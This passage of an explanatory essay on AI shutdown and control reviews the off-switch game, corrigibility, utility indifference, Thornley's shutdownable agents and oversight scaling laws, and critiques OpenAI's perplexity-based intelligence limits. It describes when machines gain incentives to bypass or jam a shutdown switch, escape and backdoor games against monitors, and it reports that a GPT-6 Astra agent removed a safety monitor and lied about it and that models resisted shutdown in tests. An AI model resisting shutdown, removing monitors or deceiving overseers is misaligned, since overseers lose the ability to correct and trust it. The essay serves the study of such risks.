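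The robot makes those estimates itself. If it is 95 per cent sure when it should be 60 per cent sure, or if it underestimates its owner's judgement, it will bypass the switch when it should wait. Even if its estimates are right, the owner must make fewer mistakes as the robot improves, or the robot will have no reason to wait. A robot that is rightly 99.9 per cent sure has no reason to wait for anyone who errs more than once in a thousand decisions.

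Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. A superintelligent machine might have similar reasons to keep its off switch away from adults.

However, people do not make mistakes at a fixed rate, and may be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore consider an owner who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational owner. If β is 5, she makes the wrong choice about 45 per cent of the time when 1 point is at stake, 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are, and about once in 22,000 times when 50 points are. The robot that is 95 per cent sure would then go ahead with the 10-point action but ask about a 50-point one. This would be a reasonable division of labour if important decisions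 were easier to judge than trivial ones, but some important decisions, such as whether to approve a plan for running a power grid, are very hard to judge.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less sure than the evidence warrants. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

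The model also assumes that the robot can learn what its owner wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source, such as her diary, it might disable the switch, read the diary and then decide for itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) also describes cases in which programming mistakes in the robot's model of human values remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose the programmers left privacy off the list of things an owner might care about, and she reaches for the switch because the robot is about to publish her letters. Every hypothesis the robot has may imply that publication is good for her, in which case it would conclude that she was making a mistake.

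### When the machine knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that the machine's best choice may then be to bypass the switch, even if the human is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code made for version 1.0 or modern code made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

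| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Legacy code fails harmlessly on the new system, but modern code crashes the old one. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0 the human expects (3 − 5)/2, or −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2, or +2, so she agrees. The average over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1. Now suppose the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking. Legacy code gives +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code gives 0 on version 1.0, because she refuses, and +5 on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75, so the human is better off on average with an assistant that sometimes gives her no chance to stop it.

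The assistant could fix this by telling her which kind of code it has. She could then allow legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0, for an average of (3 + 5)/4, or 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general when the machine can pass on everything it has observed. However, they also construct games with a limited channel in which adding a single message to the machine's vocabulary changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

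Giving the human more information can also make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, because the extra digit lets the two coordinate in a way they couldn't before. If the human doesn't consider what the assistant's waiting implies about the code, extra information can even make the result worse. The machine could then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

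Garber and colleagues also prove two general results. The machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The second result is a serious problem for using the off-switch game to keep a superintelligent machine under control. People can expect to know only what they want better than the machine does, and once it has learned that too, it has no reason to defer in this model. A machine might also have far more relevant information than it could explain to a person in the time available.

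Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that bypasses the switch only when this helps the human is still a concern, because the payoffs in the model may not capture everything she cares about. For instance, she may want the last word even when this leads to a slightly worse result. Their model still assumes that the human is rational, that there is a single decision, that she and the machine share the same aims, and that asking has no downside. They don't know how often situations like their counterexamples arise in practice.

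### Accepting correction whatever the machine believes

A machine that defers because it thinks its owner knows better will stop deferring when it no longer thinks so. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already asked for something more dependable. They call a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its programmers, despite the usual incentives to resist. It must let them alter it or switch it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any new machines it builds must also be corrigible.

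A machine that is uncertain about human values may still resist correction. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine built to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, whatever that turns out to involve. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

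They then study a simpler task, which is to give a machine a utility function (a scale of value for outcomes) that makes it respond properly to a shutdown button. It should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not press it or cause anyone else to do so;
4. make sure that any machines it builds also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

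The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose the machine expects 10 points from continuing its work. If its designers award it 4 points for shutting down on command, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If they award it 20, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something dreadful. An award of exactly 10 removes both reasons, but only until the value of continuing changes. For example, if the machine wins the lottery and can do more with the money, it has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

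Stuart Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, adjusts the award continually. Whenever someone presses the button, the machine receives compensation that raises or lowers its expected score to what it would have been if nobody had pressed it. Soares and colleagues find two faults in their version of this technique.

The first concerns other machines. Suppose the machine writes software for bulldozers and could, with a little extra effort, make them stop when someone presses the button. If nobody presses the button, the extra effort leaves the machine worse off. If somebody does, the compensation cancels any benefit from the bulldozers stopping. The machine will therefore not make even the smallest extra effort to ensure that they stop, which breaks the fourth condition.

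The other fault is a kind of wishful thinking. Suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The compensation for a press matches that figure, so the machine's expected score is 10 either way. It therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button after the coin lands cannot change how it landed.

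Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception. A machine with a reason to deceive would look for a method that the definition of "deception" did not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They preferred a machine with no reason to deceive, but did not know how to specify one.

Their failed attempts show that a designer would need to define terms such as "manipulate" and "shut down." It is unclear, for example, how a machine should shut down if someone presses the button while it is putting up a building. Stopping all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first would keep parts of the machine running for days. They mention intelligence only to explain that the problem arises when a machine has "enough autonomy and general intelligence" to think of disabling the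 button or manipulating its programmers. Because they name each dangerous option, a developer could test for each one without defining general intelligence.

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt express the shutdown problem as a chain of influences. The machine makes a decision that affects the human, the human gives an instruction, and the machine decides how to respond. Its response determines whether it and any machines it has created shut down, which affects the outcome for the human. A machine solves the problem if the expected value to the human is at least zero. The chain covers manipulation as well as disobedience, because the machine's first decision can influence which instruction the human gives. The paper defines the problem by what the machine does, not by how intelligent it is.

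Nayebi (2026), who restates the five conditions, finds corrigibility attractive because designers would only have to make sure that people could still correct the machine, rather than specify all of human value.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to show exactly why the shutdown problem is hard by proving three theorems about agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, one condition is that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available. Another is that its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. An agent that meets all the conditions will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it expects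 to do more good by being off.

*The Shutdown Problem* adds that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it values the distant future, the more it will sacrifice to influence the shutdown button. This is awkward for developers, because long projects need patient agents.

Thornley's solution drops an assumption that most decision theorists take for granted, that a rational agent can compare any two outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent would prefer a good one-hour run to a bad one-hour run, but would have no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run.

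Suppose an agent makes 10 paper clips an hour and has a 50 per cent chance of being shut down after the first hour. Otherwise it runs for a second hour and makes 20 in total. By using up material for one clip, it could jam the shutdown button and reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent. An ordinary agent compares the average number of clips each choice yields. Leaving the button alone yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20, or 15 clips, while jamming it yields 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19, or 18, so it jams the button. Thornley's agent ignores how its choice changes the probability of a short or long run. It compares 9 clips with 10 for a short run and 19 with 20 for a long one. Jamming the button is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone.

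Thornley proves that agents with preferences of this kind behave this way if some other conditions also hold. Whether training can produce such preferences in a very capable machine is an empirical question. A companion paper, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, suggests giving the agent less reward each time it chooses a run of the same length again, so that it learns to vary between short and long runs. *Towards shutdownable agents* continues this work and cites several experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models resisted shutdown in toy settings.

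Critics have argued that gaps in an agent's preferences would lead it to make choices that are plainly bad for it. For example, the paper-clip agent might start with a guaranteed short run and 10 clips. It has no preference between this and a long run with 20 clips, so it might swap. It also has no preference between the long run and a short run with 9 clips, so it might swap again and end up with a worse short run than it started with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems intended to show that agents with such gaps can avoid these choices. In the example, the agent could remember that it once had 10 clips and refuse any short run with fewer.

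*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the off-switch game. The machine is still unsure what the human wants, but each of its possible acts now includes a yes-or-no shutdown instruction. One requirement is that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown must be independent of each other. If they were linked, a stronger preference for doing the task might bring a stronger preference for staying on.

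All of these proposals specify control through the machine's objectives or its beliefs about people, and none requires a general definition of intelligence. But somebody also has to check whether a real machine meets the specification, and the checker may be less capable than the machine.

### Overseers weaker than the machines they oversee

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the abilities of the overseer and the system being overseen. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or contain the other, Houdini, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess.

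An Elo rating is a number calculated from wins and losses. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. If the Guard's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

If the two players have equal ratings, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/2. That chance falls to about 24 per cent when the Guard is 200 points behind, 1/11 (about 9 per cent) at 400 points behind, and 1/101 (about 1 per cent) at 800.

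Engels and colleagues rated each model as a Guard and as Houdini, and compared both ratings with a general rating. They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, extra ability makes no difference, as with toddlers playing chess. Above that, skill rises in a straight line. Finally it levels off, because even a superintelligence can only draw at noughts and crosses against someone who plays perfectly.

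They tested this on a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in that series, and eventually 21, whatever the opponent does. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the three stages, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy.

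The four main games are closer to oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent among them. The villagers are the Guards.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, the Guard, has to pick the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a computer program and the Guard has to detect it.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

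More capable Guards generally did better in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and their skill grew faster with general ability than Houdini's did. Debaters hardly improved with general ability, which is encouraging for the use of debate as a check. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's skill grew faster. More capable models were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working flaw.

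The next question was whether a weak overseer could control a much stronger machine in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then count as trusted and oversee an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose the final machine is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill as either Guard or Houdini. If Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, a single stage succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. Two stages with gaps of 200 points succeed about 24 per cent of the time each, or about 6 per cent together, so the extra stage hurts. Now suppose the game favours the Guard by 400 points when general ability is equal. A single stage then succeeds half the time, while two stages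 succeed about 76 per cent of the time each, or about 58 per cent together. In this example, working in stages can help only if the game already favours the Guard.

Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured to find the best number of stages for each game. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
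| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The chances fall further as the gap widens.

These are poor odds, but they are not a forecast of how often people will lose control of AI. The models were instructed to play Houdini, and they described escapes rather than carrying them out. The hidden flaws were simpler than those in real attacks. The estimates are also based on the assumption that the stages are independent, but a mistake at one could affect the next. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

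Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually yield an estimate of the risk of losing control. They point out that the number of times the risk arises would also matter. If oversight has a 10 per cent chance of failing permanently on each occasion, the chance that humans are still in control falls below one half after seven occasions. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent, this takes 69 occasions.

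### Ratings and definitions

An Elo rating measures a player's strength without defining what that strength is, so people can predict who will win without knowing why. The scale has no natural zero. As *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes, adding a constant to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing unless we know who the other players are. If a law used Elo ratings to limit how far machines could outdo people, people would therefore have to play too.

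A single rating also works only if players can be ranked roughly in one order of ability. Suppose three programs play each other. The first always beats the second, the second always beats the third, and the third always beats the first. Each wins half its games, so they all get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair, although the winner of each game is certain. Müller's objection to ranking all agents by intelligence applies here too, and an overseer who relied on the ratings could be badly wrong about a particular machine.

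Engels and colleagues use the word "intelligence" throughout their study but don't define it. Their proxy for general intelligence is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They acknowledge that the ratings are imperfect, and suggest that some weaker models departed from the expected pattern because the votes reflect people's preferences as well as a model's ability.

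For models that already exist, developers could measure the capability gap without the proxy by pitting the overseer against the machine at the task that matters and counting the results. They need a general scale to say anything about a machine nobody has built yet, because they have to extend the line beyond the last model that played. A better theory of intelligence might show how far the line continues. Engels and colleagues assume in their estimates for the four games that it never levels off, though it did in the counting game, where even a superintelligent opponent cannot win once a Guard has said "16".

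## OpenAI's proposal to limit how smart AI may become

Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight becomes less likely to succeed as a machine gets further ahead of its overseer, so one way to keep control would be to stop machines from getting too far ahead. In November 2026 OpenAI asked the rest of the industry to consider this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on OpenAI's website on 22 November. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, set out the principles on the same site in *People must remain in control of the future*.

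Unlike the off-switch game and the proofs about programs, this proposal needs a measure of intelligence, because people would be limiting how intelligent the machine is.

### The limits and the conditions for passing them

OpenAI's first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They would let the limits change as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow. Both changes would loosen the limits, and Altman and Brockman mention nothing that would tighten them.

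The second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The standard would be the same for everyone, so that a cautious company did not fall behind a careless one. Altman and Brockman give the example of OpenAI itself, which in September 2026 paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It did so at what they call "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

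At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of trouble. Pachocki wants developers to stay within the common limits until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to these chain-of-thought monitors. The same article says OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

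Pachocki thinks there is little time. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects existing methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of being tested. He also thinks AI research could set off a rapid series of advances in training "as soon as 2027". AI will probably help with monitoring too, but he doubts it will help enough to keep up.

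None of this is a rule yet, and Pachocki, Altman and Brockman do not give a number for the first limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that did not. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found Pachocki had not specified what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the role governments might play is also undecided. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

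### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ", and on other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a comma. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The tester then looks at the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If those probabilities are p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>n</sub>, then

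cross-entropy loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>)/n

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079)/3, or 1.386, and the perplexity is e<sup>1.386</sup>, or 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

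Apart from its sign, this is the logarithmic rule that Yudkowsky and Soares describe for scoring forecasts. The loss also shows how far the model could compress the text. A good compression program uses few bits for likely tokens and more for unlikely ones. It can store a token with a probability of 1/2 in one bit, 1/4 in two bits and 1/8 in three, so the text in the example would take six bits. A better predictor would make the file smaller, which is why Pachocki calls language models "compressors".

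Pachocki gives compression such importance because of how companies build these models. They first train a model to predict an enormous collection of text, a stage known as pretraining. Then they use other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining and that the later techniques draw them out. If so, tracking the pretraining loss means monitoring the stage where most of these abilities originate. He adds that tests of particular skills go out of date, because GPT-2 would fail most modern ones and GPT-4 came close to full marks on most of the old ones. Pretraining loss, he says, can compare models from different periods.

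### The scores and what came with them

OpenAI published scores for its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Each score is a loss, the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. OpenAI held it out of training so that a model could not score well just by memorizing it.

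The following table adds the perplexity and the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token, on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural ones. (The typical probability is 1 divided by the perplexity.)

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of a chain of thought |
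| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50–51% | More new abilities expected, of unknown kinds |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. The newer model's loss is 0.15 lower per token than GPT-4's (0.76 versus 0.91), which comes to 15 over 100 tokens. The newer model therefore gives the code that programmers wrote a probability about three million (e<sup>15</sup>) times higher than GPT-4 does.

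For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems. Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single thread on the company's messaging system.

Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. Yudkowsky put it more strongly: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear where (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This makes it hard to choose a limit. If developers agreed to stop at 0.72, they would stay out of the range where OpenAI expects the next abilities, but a dangerous one might appear as early as 0.74, or not until 0.60. OpenAI says it does not know what the new abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

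The curve also has a long flat stretch. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. During that period OpenAI's models roughly doubled their score on Hendrycks's list of abilities, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress. Mowshowitz concludes that this progress came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3, and it is much lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, in a footnote to his essay.

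The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's change in how text is divided into tokens. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and each is harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are, which could account for part of the flat stretch.

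### Four weaknesses that Pachocki lists

Pachocki himself names four problems with perplexity as a shared measure, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes at length. First, companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. The software writer Andrew O'Shei adds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026) that models of equal ability can score differently because they divide text into tokens differently.

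For example, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so the first has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. If the limit prohibited a loss below 0.90 per token, only the first model would violate it. A company could therefore stay within the limit by switching to longer tokens.

Regulators could prevent this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which is the same for both models. They would still have to choose a text. A model trained mostly on biology papers might predict OpenAI's code worse than a model trained on a lot of similar code, but know more about viruses. OpenAI also cannot simply publish its test, because other companies' models might then learn it during training.

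In at least one comparison between companies, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, supports OpenAI's effort, though PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he considers scores from different companies not directly comparable. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. An independent inspector with a secret test could solve that problem if the companies agreed on one.

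The second weakness is that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. O'Shei objects that it "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", a password that lets software use another service. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind make the related point that low perplexity does not prove accuracy. A model can score well by predicting a popular mistake, because it is scored on predicting what somebody wrote.

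Third, perplexity does not capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki's main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Changing the software around a model can have the same effect, as the change of harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

The fourth is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some of what programmers type is arbitrary. One person calls a variable "total" and another calls it "sum", and even a very intelligent model can't always predict which. This sets a floor that no model's loss can get below. Suppose the floor is 0.60. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has halved its removable loss, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement cuts the removable loss by only about a sixth, from 0.46 to 0.38. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity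 will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If so, a series of equally spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps as models approached the floor, when people would have the most reason to be careful.

### "Relative to people"

Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart AI becomes compared with people, but the formula for perplexity does not compare a model with people. As Brock explains in another essay in Notes from the Circus, a modern IQ score measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group, which is set at 100. A real "model IQ" of this kind would measure how far a machine was above or below the average human. To compare a loss of 0.76 with human performance, someone would have to give people the same test.

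Buck Shlegeris and co-authors tried something similar in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). One experiment measured how often people guessed the next token correctly, and another estimated their perplexity. In both, people did worse than even relatively small models such as Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers. By this measure, machines had overtaken people before ChatGPT existed. But nobody worried about losing control to Ada, which struggled with problems a schoolchild could solve.

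The result is understandable because pretraining consists entirely of predicting tokens, while people use language to get things done and hardly ever practise guessing someone else's next word. An engineer may understand exactly what a piece of code has to do and still fail to predict how a colleague will write it.

Perplexity therefore cannot provide the comparison that Altman and Brockman's first principle needs. A rule that no model may predict text better than people do would have prohibited Ada. A rule could instead allow models a certain lead over people, but the lead would depend mostly on how bad people are at an unusual game. Altman and Brockman also intend the limit to rise as human abilities grow. Doctors could become much better at diagnosis, or engineers at finding flaws in software, without becoming better at predicting tokens, and the limit would then stay where it was.

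OpenAI could answer that perplexity only marks where each threshold is, and that the comparison with people comes from the condition for passing it. Monitorability compares the model with people because it depends on both what the model does and what people can follow. On this reading, "relative to people" would mean relative to people's ability to oversee the machine. Developers could test that ability directly, for example with a version of the Backdoor Code game in which human reviewers, using their usual tools, play the Guard.

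Perplexity can still be useful if developers can test monitorability directly. They could test every new model and stop when the reviewers started to fail, but they can only test a model they have already built. A developer deciding whether to train a larger one needs some estimate of how far it will be from the models that reviewers have managed to monitor. Pretraining loss can help with that estimate, even if it is a poor guide to how the model compares with a person.

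### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Brock's more basic objection, in Notes from the Circus, is that whatever intelligence turns out to be, nobody has shown that it is a quantity. He quotes an earlier essay in which Altman claimed that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Under this formula, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which makes sense only if intelligence has a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of it.

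His argument relies on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. For Michell, an attribute is a quantity only if its instances are related "both ordinally and additively". Length meets both conditions because people can order planks by length, and a three-metre plank is exactly as long as a one-metre plank and a two-metre plank laid end to end. Nationalities can't be ordered or added in this way. Michell argued that scientists have to establish whether an attribute has this structure before they can claim to measure it, and that psychologists had built tests without doing so.

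Some scales rank things without measuring how much they differ. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Brock thinks IQ is similar. It has no zero, so it makes no sense to say that someone who scores 140 has twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. For machines, he cites Leike and Hutter's result that changing the reference machine can reorder the agents on Legg and Hutter's scale.

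The best-known reply comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he found that children who scored above average on one mental test tended to score above average on the others. He attributed this to a single general factor, now called g, that contributes to every kind of intellectual work. The pattern has held up for more than a century. If there were nothing general to measure, it would be surprising for the same people to do best so often on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial puzzles.

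Brock accepts the pattern but not the explanation. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same correlations can appear without a general factor. In their model, separate mental processes help each other develop. A child with a good memory, for instance, may learn words faster, and a larger vocabulary may then make arguments easier to follow. After some years, children who are ahead in one ability tend to be ahead in the others, even though no single factor caused this. The test scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

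The two explanations have different consequences for a limit on machines. If a single underlying quantity produces all of a machine's abilities, developers can restrain them all by limiting it. If the abilities are separate and have only tended to improve together, a company could keep one below the limit and train the others. OpenAI's history partly supports each explanation. New abilities appeared as the loss fell, which is what Pachocki would expect if pretraining is the common source. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, abilities improved a great deal while the loss hardly changed.

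Loss itself meets Michell's conditions, at least as a measure of prediction errors. The total loss on two chapters is the loss on the first plus the loss on the second. But Pachocki evidently thinks a given drop in loss is not a fixed amount of intelligence, since he expects the same drop to mean more when loss is near its minimum.

Brock's objection weakens the first of Altman and Brockman's principles more than the second. A threshold requires only a ranking, so that people can tell which models are past it. A watchmaker, for example, can refuse any crystal below 7 on the Mohs scale without knowing how much harder an 8 is than a 7. But deciding "how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence" requires a measure of the distance between them. If intelligence has no amounts, that question may have no answer, and society would have to decide something more specific, such as which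 tasks a machine may do without a person who can check its work.

### What a limit needs from its measure

A limit does not need a true measure of the thing people worry about. Police enforce drunk-driving laws with a breath test, which measures alcohol rather than fitness to drive. Nobody had to define fitness to drive before using the test. It works because nearly everyone drives worse after more alcohol, though it misses some dangerous drivers, such as those who have not slept for two days.

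A limit on perplexity could work like a breath test for drivers if danger reliably rose as perplexity fell. The evidence is mixed. At least one dangerous ability has followed this pattern, since OpenAI's models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws as their loss fell below 0.80. But later training or better software can make one model far more capable than another with the same loss, so the limit could miss some dangerous models.

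The comparison with drivers also overstates how well a perplexity limit would work, because AI companies try to make their models more capable, whereas most drivers don't try to become more dangerous while staying under the alcohol limit. A limit on pretraining loss alone would give companies a reason to move money into reinforcement learning instead. The loss would then stop falling while abilities continued to grow, so the past relationship between the two would not reliably predict future abilities.

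Perplexity does have an advantage over most tests of ability, because developers can see it while they are still training a model and could stop before the model crossed a limit. With many other tests, they learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Perplexity is probably also harder for a model to cheat on. An AI that recognises an exam might deliberately fail it, but pretraining rewards every better prediction, so the AI has less opportunity to hide its ability.

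Several people who study these risks think this makes perplexity useful despite its faults. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around". He also quotes Tenobrus, who is not sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because much recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently. A company that finds a better training method can train a more capable model with the same computing power, and the improvement would show up in the model's loss. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if companies' scores are not comparable at first, because the most useful information is how each company's models compare with its own earlier ones.

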